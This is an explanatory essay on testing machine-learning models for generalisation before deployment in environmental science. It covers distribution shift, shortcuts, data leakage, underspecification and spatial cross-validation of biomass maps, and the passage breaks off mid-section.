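# Testing generalisation and understanding mechanisms before predictive machine-learning models are deployed

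## What does it mean for a model to generalise and to be understood?

A predictive model is a function that uses measurements to estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's river flow, the species in a photograph or the carbon in an unsurveyed forest. A machine-learning model gets that function from past examples, whereas a process-based model computes its estimate from stated physical, chemical or biological relations. A model generalises when it predicts well for cases not used to fit it. Deploying a model means using its outputs in real decisions. Two separate concerns before deployment are whether the model will still predict well under the conditions where it is used and whether anyone knows why it predicts as it does.

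Environmental scientists were slow to adopt machine learning. Hsieh (2022), in *Evolution of machine learning in environmental science*, dates the start of rapid growth to the mid-2010s, and natural resource management lagged further. Frey (2020), in *Putting machine learning to use in natural resource management*, searched the main journals in 2019 and 2020 and got nearly 6,000 hits, but found only 32 papers that applied machine learning to natural resources. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, describe much wider use. Models now identify animals in camera-trap pictures, detect bird calls and gunshots in sound recordings, and map biomass and land-use change from satellites. In the British Bat Survey, volunteers put out acoustic sensors, an algorithm identifies the species, and specialists check the rare and difficult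 calls. The resulting population trends feed into official assessments of conservation status.

### Fitting a model and testing it

Whoever builds a model chooses its inputs, the outcome it should predict and a loss function, which scores how wrong a prediction is (for instance, by the squared difference from the true value). A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers in the model, called parameters, until the average loss on the training data is low. A low training loss is weak evidence that the model will predict new cases well, because a flexible model can fit chance features of its training examples as well as the general pattern. This is called overfitting, and it is why developers hold some data back. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the usual random split into training data to fit each candidate model, validation data to choose its settings, and test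 data to estimate the error.

Frey, for example, used 24 summary variables to predict ecological success in 122 case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems. He trained on 80% of the cases, tested on the remaining 20%, and also ran a five-fold cross-validation, which holds back each fifth of the data in turn. He tried 5,000 settings for each method. The best neural network explained 89% of the variance in the test set, and the best linear regression explained 52%. The best result from so many runs on about two dozen test cases is bound to be inflated, so the medians he reports, 68% for neural networks and 27% for linear regression, are the safer comparison.

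What exactly does such a test measure? Write P for the distribution behind the training data, meaning how often each combination of inputs and outcome turns up there, and Q for the distribution that the model meets in deployment. The expected errors under the two are

R_P(f) = E_P L(f(X), Y)  and  R_Q(f) = E_Q L(f(X), Y)

where f is the model, X the inputs, Y the outcome, L the loss, and E_P and E_Q averages over P and Q. Nobody can compute R_P exactly, since that would take every case that P could produce. But a random held-back sample consists of draws from P, so its average loss lands near R_P, and nearer as the sample grows. Q appears nowhere in this argument. The held-back cases come from the same sites, seasons, instruments and survey habits as the training cases, and a larger sample only gives a sharper estimate of R_P. The blog post Mindful Modeler's *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning*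 puts the distinction well: splitting the data deals with generalisation from seen to unseen cases, while generalisation from training to application costs further assumptions and further work.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, ask whether anything can guarantee that accuracy carries over to deployment. Nothing can without assumptions about how the deployment distribution Q relates to the training distribution P. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" is now labelled "dog" and vice versa. This change can't be detected from the pictures alone. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that no algorithm can withstand every shift, so we have to state, test and exploit assumptions about the shift.

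### Three ways in which conditions change

The usual assumptions come from splitting a distribution into factors. The probability of inputs x and outcome y occurring together is p(x), how common the inputs are, times p(y|x), how probable the outcome is given those inputs. It also equals p(y) times p(x|y). Each kind of distribution shift changes one of these factors.

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x). For example, flux towers measure how much carbon dioxide and water vapour an ecosystem exchanges with the air, and scientists train models on these records to estimate the exchange where there is no tower. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses 207 towers, concentrated in Europe and North America. A model trained on them and applied to the tropics will meet warm, wet conditions far more often than it did in training. If only the mix of inputs changes, reweighting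 the test errors can correct the score. In an invented example, wetlands make up 5% of the test cases and 20% of the land that the model will map. Counting each wetland error four times and every other error 0.84 times turns the measured error under P into an estimate of the error under Q. The general weight is q(x)/p(x), the frequency of an input in deployment divided by its frequency in training.

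Label shift changes how common the outcomes are, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs each outcome produces. The assumption suits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as an animal causes its picture. Suppose a camera-trap model distinguishes lynx from wildcats, and a picture of a lynx is twice as likely as a picture of a wildcat to show a certain blurred shape. Where the two species are equally common, the blur is a lynx 67% of the time. In a valley where the animals look the same but lynx make up a tenth of the cats, it is a lynx 18% of the time.

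Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same inputs go with a different outcome. Soil and the plants under the canopy affect an ecosystem's fluxes, but global data on them are patchy or missing, so models for global maps largely leave them out. Two sites with the same temperature, sunlight and greenness measured from space can then differ in what they exchange with the air. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift because the change happens outside the learning procedure and correcting for it requires new information, such as newly labelled cases.

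In practice, these kinds of shift can occur together, and the remedy depends on which of them lowered the model's accuracy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, discuss a model with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. They divide such a drop into one part due to different inputs and another due to a different relation between inputs and outcome. More varied training data may fix a drop that comes from the inputs. If the relation has changed, the model needs labelled data from Maryland or inputs it previously lacked.

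Fries and colleagues made a similar division for three tests: later years at the same towers, randomly chosen new towers, and the 40 towers with the highest average temperature. They measured covariate shift by how well a second model could learn to tell training inputs from test inputs. They then reweighted the test cases to match the training mix and treated any remaining rise in error as concept shift. Covariate shift increased across the three tests in that order, as did the typical hourly error of the best model for evapotranspiration (water loss from plants and soil), which rose from 3.9 to 4.7 to 5.6 in the benchmark's scaled units. Concept shift, however, was pronounced for later years at the same towers, seemingly the mildest test, and smaller for the randomly chosen new towers.

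Reweighting works only where training and deployment inputs overlap. For an input that never occurs under P, the weight q(x)/p(x) requires dividing by zero, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that without overlap the usual measure of concept shift is not even well defined. Predicting for inputs unlike any in the training data is called extrapolation, as opposed to interpolation among inputs that the data cover. Geographic distance does not determine which one a prediction requires. A site on another continent with familiar climate and vegetation may require only interpolation, while a well-measured river in an unprecedented drought requires extrapolation. A hot, wet site also requires extrapolation if the training data include only hot, dry sites and cool, wet ones. In extrapolation, the data no longer constrain the model, so its output depends on its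 form. A linear regression continues its straight line, and ordinary decision trees return a constant. Nelson, Prim and colleagues therefore say in *Key considerations*, a primer for natural resource managers, that the make-up of the training data is probably the most important thing to ask about. Managers might ask, for example, whether predictions based on data from Midwestern corn fields will hold in Georgia, or how many droughts the data include and how severe they were.

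### A shortcut in numbers

Here is an invented case. A model sorts aerial photographs of forest plots into infested and healthy. In the training data most pictures of infested plots date from autumn and most pictures of healthy plots from summer, so low autumn light usually goes with infestation. The light is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in the conditions of use. Suppose the model is right in 95% of cases where light and outcome agree (autumn and infested, or summer and healthy) and in 20% of cases where they do not. If they agree in a share a of cases, then

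accuracy = 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a) = 0.20 + 0.75a

They agree in 90% of training cases, which gives an accuracy of 87.5%. Agreement is also 90% in a random held-back sample, so test accuracy is the same, and with 10,000 test photographs the standard error is only a third of a percentage point. The forest service then flies its surveys in both seasons, regardless of the state of the trees. Agreement falls to 50% and accuracy to 57.5%. The error rate more than triples, from 12.5% to 42.5%, although the model has not changed.

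A model that ignores the light and is right 80% of the time everywhere would score 7.5 points lower on the test than the shortcut model, so a developer who chose by test score would choose the shortcut model. The model that ignores the light would do better in the field whenever agreement fell below 80%.

Whether this is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the photographs show. If the tree crowns alone are enough to tell whether a plot is infested, p(y|x) has stayed the same, so this is covariate shift and a better model could have been right in both settings. If they are not, this is concept shift, because an ambiguous photograph in autumn light was more likely to come from an infested plot in training than it is in use.

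Anyone who has the date of each photograph and suspects that the model relies on season can find the fault without examining the model's internals. They can split the test set into the roughly 9,000 cases where season and outcome agree and the 1,000 where they do not, then measure accuracy on each group, which is 95% on the first and 20% on the second.

### Three things that people call understanding

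One way to understand a model is to know which inputs its predictions depend on. If brightening the forest photographs changes the prediction from "infested" to "healthy", the tester has learned that the model is sensitive to brightness. Nelson and colleagues advise managers to ask which predictors carry the most weight in a model and compare the answer with what they know of the system. If an obscure variable carries the most weight, that is a reason to find out why.

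Knowing how the model computes its prediction is a separate matter, and means knowing which internal steps lead from a dim picture to the output "infested". In a linear regression, the coefficients fully describe the computation. A large neural network may have millions of parameters, and an engineer can print all of them and still understand little about how the network reaches its prediction.

Understanding a model can also mean knowing whether its responses match the process in the world. Infestation does not change the sun's position in the sky, so a model that responds to light as if it did has the process wrong. Recognising this error takes some knowledge of forests as well as of the model. Freiesleben and Grote note that explanations can target the model itself or the phenomenon it models. They add that in machine learning, predictive performance comes first, and faithfully representing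 the structure of the world matters only as far as it helps prediction.

A person can have any of these without the others. A linear regression of infestation on brightness is completely transparent but wrong about forests. A hydrologist can vary the rainfall in a flood model's inputs and check that the predicted river responds sensibly without knowing how the network produces its figures. Even sensible responses are not conclusive, because data-driven models of the Earth system can contain subtle errors that cancel each other out, as Oldham-Dorrington, Quinting and Sobolowski (2025) warn in *The work of thought*.

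### The claim, for and against

The claim examined here is that nobody should deploy a predictive model without both evidence that it generalises to the conditions of use and an understanding of why it predicts as it does. Oldham-Dorrington and colleagues come close to this claim, calling for standard tests on cases outside the training data and checks on whether a model reproduces known processes. Their opinion piece includes no experiment, but it contains the simplest argument for the claim. Observations cover only a small part of the possible behaviour of the atmosphere and oceans, and no one can test a model on data from a climate that has not happened yet. Theory offers little guidance on how a model performs outside its sample. Confidence in such predictions therefore has to come from knowledge of the system, and that knowledge can support a prediction only if the model's responses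 agree with it.

The simplest argument against requiring that a model be understood is that a decision-maker needs a good prediction and can check predictions against outcomes. Beven, a hydrologist who is not enthusiastic about deep-learning models, accepts this argument for adaptive flood forecasting and for filling gaps in records. In *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences* (2026), he writes that the means of improved prediction "is really not important" in these cases. He thinks it does matter once the inputs or the catchment change enough to produce behaviour outside the range of the training data.

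Beven also recalls that hydrologists made much the same argument decades ago for process-based models with physically meaningful parameters. They argued that such models would represent a catchment's processes better and that modellers could adjust the parameters when the catchment changed. By his account, neither hope came true, because the process descriptions were not realistic enough and the parameters were too hard to estimate.

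## Why can a model pass its tests and fail in use?

A good test score can mislead in two ways. Sometimes information about the test cases has leaked into training, so the score is a poor estimate of the model's error even under the training conditions. In other cases the estimate is sound for those conditions, but the error in use is different. This gap can come from shortcuts, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, or underspecification, which means that several different models are equally accurate on the data. The cause matters because a test that exposes one of these faults can miss another.

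### Shortcuts and unfamiliar cameras

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

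At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also pass a test on randomly held-back pictures. Varying the size of the shapes in the test would rule out pixel counting, and varying their position would rule out the position rule, so a test excludes only the shortcuts its designer thought to check for. The model's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the picture, could not have learned the position rule. They don't expect larger datasets to solve the problem, because many shortcuts come from real associations, such as cows appearing on grass, which a larger sample will also contain.

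Camera traps are a good place to study this because each camera stays in one spot. Its background hardly changes, so a species that often visits one camera becomes associated with that background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days, then tested it on odd-day pictures from the same ten cameras and on pictures from nine others. They used the last camera to choose settings. Both test sets came from the same region and had a similar mix of species.

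| What the classifier saw | Error at training cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the animal, cut out of the picture | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the background and roughly halved the error at both familiar and new cameras. But the error was still more than twice as high at new cameras, so background is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same cameras raised accuracy at new cameras by only 0.4 percentage points. Performance dropped much less for detecting an animal than for identifying it. The detection score fell only from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones, and the gap nearly closed when the system could use every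 frame in a burst.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, turned this kind of comparison into a standard task called iWildCam. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, and the test cameras do not appear in training. On all ten datasets in their benchmark, including iWildCam, models did substantially worse outside the training conditions, and existing methods for coping with distribution shift did not close the gap. Koh and colleagues chose datasets where performance fell, so these results don't show how often a shift lowers performance. They also list shifts that caused no such fall, including a change of location in pictures for self-driving cars.

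Newer, general-purpose image models have not solved the problem by themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, scored poorly on iWildCam until the researchers trained it further on camera-trap pictures.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) gives encouraging evidence that a model can work well on pictures from projects outside its training data. Fergus tested four systems on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, all from projects that contributed nothing to the training data of DeepFaune-SSA, the system he recommends. DeepFaune-SSA first locates the animal with a detector that other researchers had trained on millions of pictures from many projects, then names the species from the cropped picture. It named 90.1% correctly, and its accuracy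 stayed between 89% and 92% in desert, savanna and woodland. Two systems that locate and name the animal in a single step, trained on the same regional pictures, got 55.6% and 54.7%. Their main fault was that they found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures. SpeciesNet, a global classifier, got 53.0%. For another 31.7% of pictures it gave a correct but broader label, such as "mammal", which Fergus counted as wrong because it would not trigger an alert for a particular species.

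Fergus's result shows that a model can transfer well to new countries, though he was testing his own system and seven of its 33 animal classes never appeared in the test. He also tested the classifier on new cameras from the same projects as its training data. It scored 0.991 on macro-F1, an accuracy index that gives every species equal weight, while the full system scored 0.902 in the three new countries. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.991 comes from animals already cropped for the classifier, but they suggest that a new camera in a familiar project is an easier test than a new project.

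Testing at a new site can expose a shortcut tied to place if the developer keeps all data from some cameras or, better, from whole projects out of training. Choosing the test sites is harder when samples cluster in space. To expose a shortcut tied to season or instrument, the developer needs test data from a different season or instrument, which a new site may not provide.

### Leakage from the test data

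Camera traps often fire in bursts, and the pictures in a burst are nearly identical. Suppose that every burst has three pictures and that a developer assigns pictures at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. For a given test picture, the chance that both of its companions also went to the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test pictures have a near-copy in the training data. If the model gets 98% of those right by matching the copy, and 75% of the rest, then

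measured accuracy = 0.96 × 98% + 0.04 × 75% ≈ 97%

In use, every burst of pictures is new to the model, and accuracy is 75%. A held-back sample gives a fair estimate of the error under the training conditions only if its cases are independent of the training cases, and pictures from the same burst are not independent of each other. Beery and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each burst whole when they split training from validation data, and by using training and test pictures from different days.

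Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews that had found errors in published machine-learning work. The reviews identified 329 affected papers across 17 fields, with leakage in every field. A review of satellite imaging found problems in all 17 papers it examined, and one in clinical epidemiology found them in 48 of 71. The total is a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. It also can't be used to estimate the share of all machine-learning papers with these errors, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found them.

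One classification has eight types of leakage. Four come from poorly separating training and test data: having no test set, processing both sets together (for example, filling in missing values from their joint average), using all the data to choose the input variables, and leaving copies of the same record in both sets. A fifth is an input the model should not have. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it.

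The remaining three types arise when the test cases do not represent the conditions that the claim is about. The test cases may predate the training cases, depend on them, or be a biased sample. A random split of daily river flows can put Tuesday in the test set and Monday and Wednesday in training. The model then only has to fill a gap between two known days, whereas someone forecasting Tuesday's flow on Monday has no measurement for Wednesday. Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly than many people do. They include testing in one region and claiming accuracy in another, even if no test data influenced training and the score is sound for the region tested.

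Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was the prediction of civil war. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models, such as random forests, clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four, which nobody could have detected by reading the papers alone. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth had included variables that stood in for the outcome. With these errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

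Finding leakage requires auditing the data pipeline from the raw records to the final score. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" in which researchers argue that the test data was kept out of the training process, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases come from the conditions their claim covers. A reader still needs the code and data to check these arguments. Testing at a new site can't replace the audit because it catches only some leakage. It would reveal the burst problem, because the new pictures have no copies in training, but the blood-pressure model would probably keep its high score at a new clinic, where patients with high blood pressure take the same drugs.

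### Underspecification, or two functions that agree on all the data

Suppose that plants take up carbon more slowly after cold nights, and let x be the night temperature in degrees Celsius. Here are two candidate functions for the share of full uptake that a plant reaches:

f(x) = x/10  and  g(x) = the smaller of x/10 and 1

The function g saturates: above 10 °C, extra warmth makes no difference. If every recorded night was between 0 and 10 °C, the two functions give the same prediction for every case in the data. Their expected errors under the training distribution P are then equal too:

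R_P(f) − R_P(g) = E_P [L(f(X), Y) − L(g(X), Y)] = 0

This holds for any loss function L, any number of test cases and any way of splitting the data, because each term in the average is zero. No test within the observed range can distinguish f from g. But at 15 °C, f predicts 150% of full uptake and g predicts 100%. To choose between them, a modeller needs data from warmer nights or some other reason to believe the response levels off.

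D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same accuracy on held-back data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. For instance, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so their early curves match. But in a population with no prior immunity, about 15% of people are infected at once at the peak for the first pair, and 1.5% for the second. So even when the equations are correct, a model that fits the early data can be wrong about the peak by a factor of ten.

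The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values, among other things. On the standard test, the fifty versions averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A version's rank on the standard test only weakly predicted its rank on the pixelated copies.

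Pixelation is an artificial change, but the team found a similar pattern with a real one. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the versions' results differed more on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Only 287 pictures came from that camera type, but the team's test suggests that the small sample doesn't easily explain the extra variation. Simple models can have the same problem. The team also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among closely correlated genetic variants. The models' scores on British test data were about equal, and were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.135) to their scores on people outside the British group.

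Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, tested how machine-learning models extrapolate a response that levels off. They used a process-based model to simulate how much carbon plants take up by photosynthesis. The model multiplies factors for carbon dioxide, sunlight, leaf cover and stress from cold, dry air and dry soil. The leaf cover and stress factors level off in extreme weather, but the sunlight and carbon dioxide factors do not. The researchers generated data for the years since 1850 at sites in a similar climate zone on different continents, and added wind speed as a decoy input that has no effect on uptake. Each of the four authors then built a model without knowing which input was which.

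On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than always predicting the average, all four models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation and above 0.7 at sites on other continents. In a simulated future climate, three of the four scored below 0.6. Most of the models kept responding to their inputs about as strongly as the simulation does where nothing saturates, which indicates that they had not learned that the response levels off. The best model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of network that processes sequences. Its output has a built-in maximum, so its response had to level off somewhere.

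This is a short conference abstract about four models and simulated plants, so it can't show how common the failure is. Unlike field data, though, the simulation rules out a change in the relation between inputs and outcome as the cause, because the authors wrote the equation and kept it the same throughout. The simulation also shows that testing at new sites can miss the problem. Sites on another continent with a similar climate mostly cover the same range of weather, and within that range a model that levels off and one that doesn't can give similar predictions. The LSTM's better result is weaker evidence that it had learned the process, since a ceiling built into its design would help whether or not it had learned anything about plants.

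Refitting the model several times can expose underspecification before any outcomes from the new conditions are available. The developer changes the random seed or, better, the type of model, keeps the versions that score about equally well, and compares their predictions for the conditions of use. If the predictions differ widely, the data do not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because all the versions may share a fault. For example, fifty copies of the star-and-moon network might well all rely on position. The developer can also change one input at a time and check the response against known physics, which could reveal that the model omits a saturation effect even when all the versions agree.

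### When the relation itself changes

A model can also learn the right relation for its training data and then fail because that relation changes, which is called concept shift. Suppose a modeller working with the equation of Reimers and colleagues leaves carbon dioxide out of the inputs. Sunlight, weather and leaf cover are enough to predict uptake as long as the carbon dioxide concentration stays roughly constant. If rising carbon dioxide then increases uptake by 20% under otherwise identical conditions, predictions that used to be right on average become 17% too low (1 divided by 1.2 is 0.83). Testing on randomly held-back cases from the earlier period would not reveal this error, and neither would comparing refitted versions of the model, because they would all make it.

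Deploying a model can itself change the data it receives. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor who draws such a mark may know something that the picture does not show, so the model that is most accurate on the training pictures has to use the ink. Once the model is part of the diagnosis, it is likely to be given pictures of lesions that nobody has marked yet. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as distinct from underspecification. Training a better model on the same pictures would not fix it, because ignoring the ink would lower the test score.

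Later data can expose a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. A developer trains the model on records up to a cut-off date, tests it on later records, and repeats this with several cut-off dates to see whether the error grows with time. Fries and colleagues found pronounced concept shift at the flux towers by testing on later years.

A higher error on later data does not prove that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, because a change in the inputs can also raise the error. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because vegetation and the mix of animals changed with the seasons, which made the task harder when the data were split at a single date. Reweighting the later cases helps separate the two explanations. Reporting results for separate groups also helps, because an overall average can hide differences between them. In WILDS, a model that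 classifies land use from satellite images is trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, and Koh and colleagues report its accuracy as 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

Testing a model on later data can reveal only changes that have already happened. If the relation between inputs and outcomes shifts after the last record was collected, the first evidence will be the model's errors in use, and someone has to keep measuring outcomes to notice them.

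## How should a model be tested for places nobody has measured?

To map something like forest biomass, researchers fit a model to measurements from some places, then apply it to every cell of a grid, called the prediction domain. Few cells contain a measurement, so researchers usually judge the map by cross-validation on the measured places. The score can depend heavily on how they divide those places into folds, the groups that take turns as test data.

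Nearby places tend to be alike because they share a climate, a geology and a history of land use. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation and measure it with a variogram, which plots how much pairs of places differ against the distance between them. The curve usually rises and then levels off at a distance called the range. Field teams often sample in clusters because some places are much easier to reach than others. If a researcher splits a clustered sample at random, almost every test plot has a training plot close by, and a model can score well by reproducing the local average. That average is no use far from the clusters, where most of the map may lie.

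### Forest biomass in central Africa

Mapping studies often report their accuracy as R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a measured value, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it and ȳ is the average of the measured values. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Some researchers use the same symbol for the squared correlation between measured and predicted values. That version ignores any constant error, so a map that is 50 tonnes per hectare too high everywhere could still score 1.

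Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used the squared correlation. They took inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, averaged the plots into cells one kilometre wide, and kept 28,225 cells of stable, well-sampled forest. Their model, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were nine satellite measures of light reflected by the canopy and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

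With ten random folds, R² was 0.53 and the typical error (root mean squared error, RMSE) was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, about 19% of the average biomass. Biomass in this region is autocorrelated up to about 120 km, so the team grouped the cells into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held back one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the training average everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes per hectare, so the model's 36 inputs reduced the squared error by only about 11%.

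The team also tested single cells after removing every training cell within a chosen radius. R² was 0.50 with no cells removed, about 0.15 at 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. An unfamiliar climate is unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers used only test cells whose conditions stayed within the range of the remaining training data. A second model, given only latitude and longitude, did about as well at every distance. The 36 inputs were also enough to locate a cell to within about 25 km, so the random forest could use them as a proxy for location. Modellers often check for a spatial pattern in a model's errors, but that check would not have revealed the problem here, because the errors from the random test had no such pattern.

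*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites similar gaps that Ludwig and colleagues found in global maps in 2023. For the abundance of nematodes, which are tiny soil worms, R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones. For specific leaf area, a leaf's area divided by its dry mass, it was 0.62 and 0.30. Ploton's team had already examined a global nematode map whose makers reported 0.86 with random folds, and got 0.8 from the same data using coordinates alone. The 0.46 and 0.86 come from different analyses, so only the gap within each analysis is informative.

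### The dispute over separated folds

Roberts and colleagues argued in 2017, as Ploton's team did later, that random folds are the wrong test for autocorrelated data, because a test point within the autocorrelation range of the training data is not independent of it. They recommended holding back whole blocks of the map or leaving a buffer around each test point.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the premise. A finished map has some definite error at each of its N cells, and its accuracy is a summary of those errors:

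RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (ẑᵢ − zᵢ)² ]

where ẑᵢ is the mapped value in cell i and zᵢ the true one. If a survey team draws cells by lot and measures them, the average squared error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average squared error of the map. The drawing of lots makes the sampled errors independent of each other, however strongly the forest is autocorrelated. Some of the chosen cells will lie right beside training plots, as they should, since part of the map does too.

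This is design-based assessment. It requires a probability sample, in which every cell has some chance of selection and the team knows that chance for each cell it selects. The chances need not be equal, so a team could sample remote highlands at half the usual rate and count each highland cell twice. The method also gives valid confidence intervals, which cross-validation on an opportunistic sample cannot guarantee.

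Wadoux and colleagues compared several ways of estimating a model's error on a block of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any model. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest and estimated its error with each method, repeating this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. Random folds gave nearly the right error when the training cells formed a regular grid or were scattered at random, but underestimated it when the cells were clustered. Spatial folds overestimated the error. Leaving a 350 km buffer around each test point greatly overestimated it in all three patterns.

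An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a biomass map is off by 20 tonnes per hectare on average close to a plot and by 60 tonnes far from any plot. Random folds mostly test close to other plots and report about 20. Widely separated folds report about 60. The true average depends on how much of the map is close to a plot:

clustered plots, 10% of the map close: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56

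scattered plots, 90% of the map close: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24

Separated folds give nearly the right accuracy for the first map and a badly wrong one for the second, while random folds do the opposite. The central African plots resemble the first case, since they come from 113 logging concessions with large unsampled areas between them. Wadoux and colleagues' objection therefore does not justify the figure of 0.53, and they also found random folds too optimistic for clustered data. The figure of 0.14 is not the accuracy of the whole map either. Ploton and colleagues also gave each map cell the R² that their buffer test had found for its distance from the nearest plot.

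The two camps were also partly estimating different things. Wadoux and colleagues want the average error over one particular map. They complain that some advocates of spatial folds claim to be validating the model instead, without saying what that means. It could reasonably mean testing whether the model would work in a distant region. A buffered test provides evidence about that, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of a map whose locations are mostly close to its plots.

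A probability sample would settle the matter, and Wadoux and colleagues think collecting one is feasible even for global maps, citing existing assessments of land cover and biomass. Most mapmakers, however, use whatever data others have gathered. The recent paper *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data*, for example, describes national forest inventories whose methods differ between countries and whose data are mostly restricted. The mapmakers had no reference measurements for biomass below ground, so they could not validate that part. Scale is also a problem, because a small plot does not measure the same thing as the map cell around it.

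### Choosing folds to match the map

Without a probability sample, a researcher can still try to make the cross-validation about as hard as the mapping. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, do this by matching distances. Their method is called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching, or kNNDM, and it compares two sets of distances. One runs from each cell of the map to its nearest training point. The other runs from each test point to the nearest point in the folds used for training. Let G_map(r) be the share of map cells with a training point within distance r, and G_cv(r) the same share for the test points. The mismatch between them is the Wasserstein statistic,

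W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_map(r)| dr

which is the area between the two curves. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap after sorting each list from shortest to longest. Take an invented map with four cells, at 10, 20, 30 and 40 km from the nearest plot, and three ways of making the folds:

| Folds | Distances from test points to training points (km) | W (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 22.5 |
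| Large blocks | 30, 50, 60, 80 | 30 |
| Medium clusters | 8, 22, 33, 37 | 2.5 |

The random folds make the test too easy and the large blocks make it too hard. The method would choose the medium clusters.

The algorithm first checks whether the training points are clustered relative to the map, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distances among training points with the distances from map cells to training points. If the points are not significantly clustered, it returns random folds. Otherwise it groups the points by their coordinates, trying up to 100 different numbers of clusters, from the number of folds to the number of training points. It merges each set of clusters into the required number of folds, computes W for each result and keeps the folds with the smallest W.

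Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this method on an invented environmental variable for the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points in five patterns from regular to strongly clustered. The error estimates were reasonably reliable in all five. Across many candidate folds, W explained between 60% and 73% of the variation in how far the estimated error was from the true error, depending on the accuracy measure. W is useful because a mapmaker can calculate it without knowing the true error. On 4,000 clustered points, the method took 1.2 minutes, compared with 4.8 days for an earlier version that held back one point at a time.

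In 2026 Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns, drawing 100 samples for each. They compared the distances in each kind of test with those the model meets when it fills in the map:

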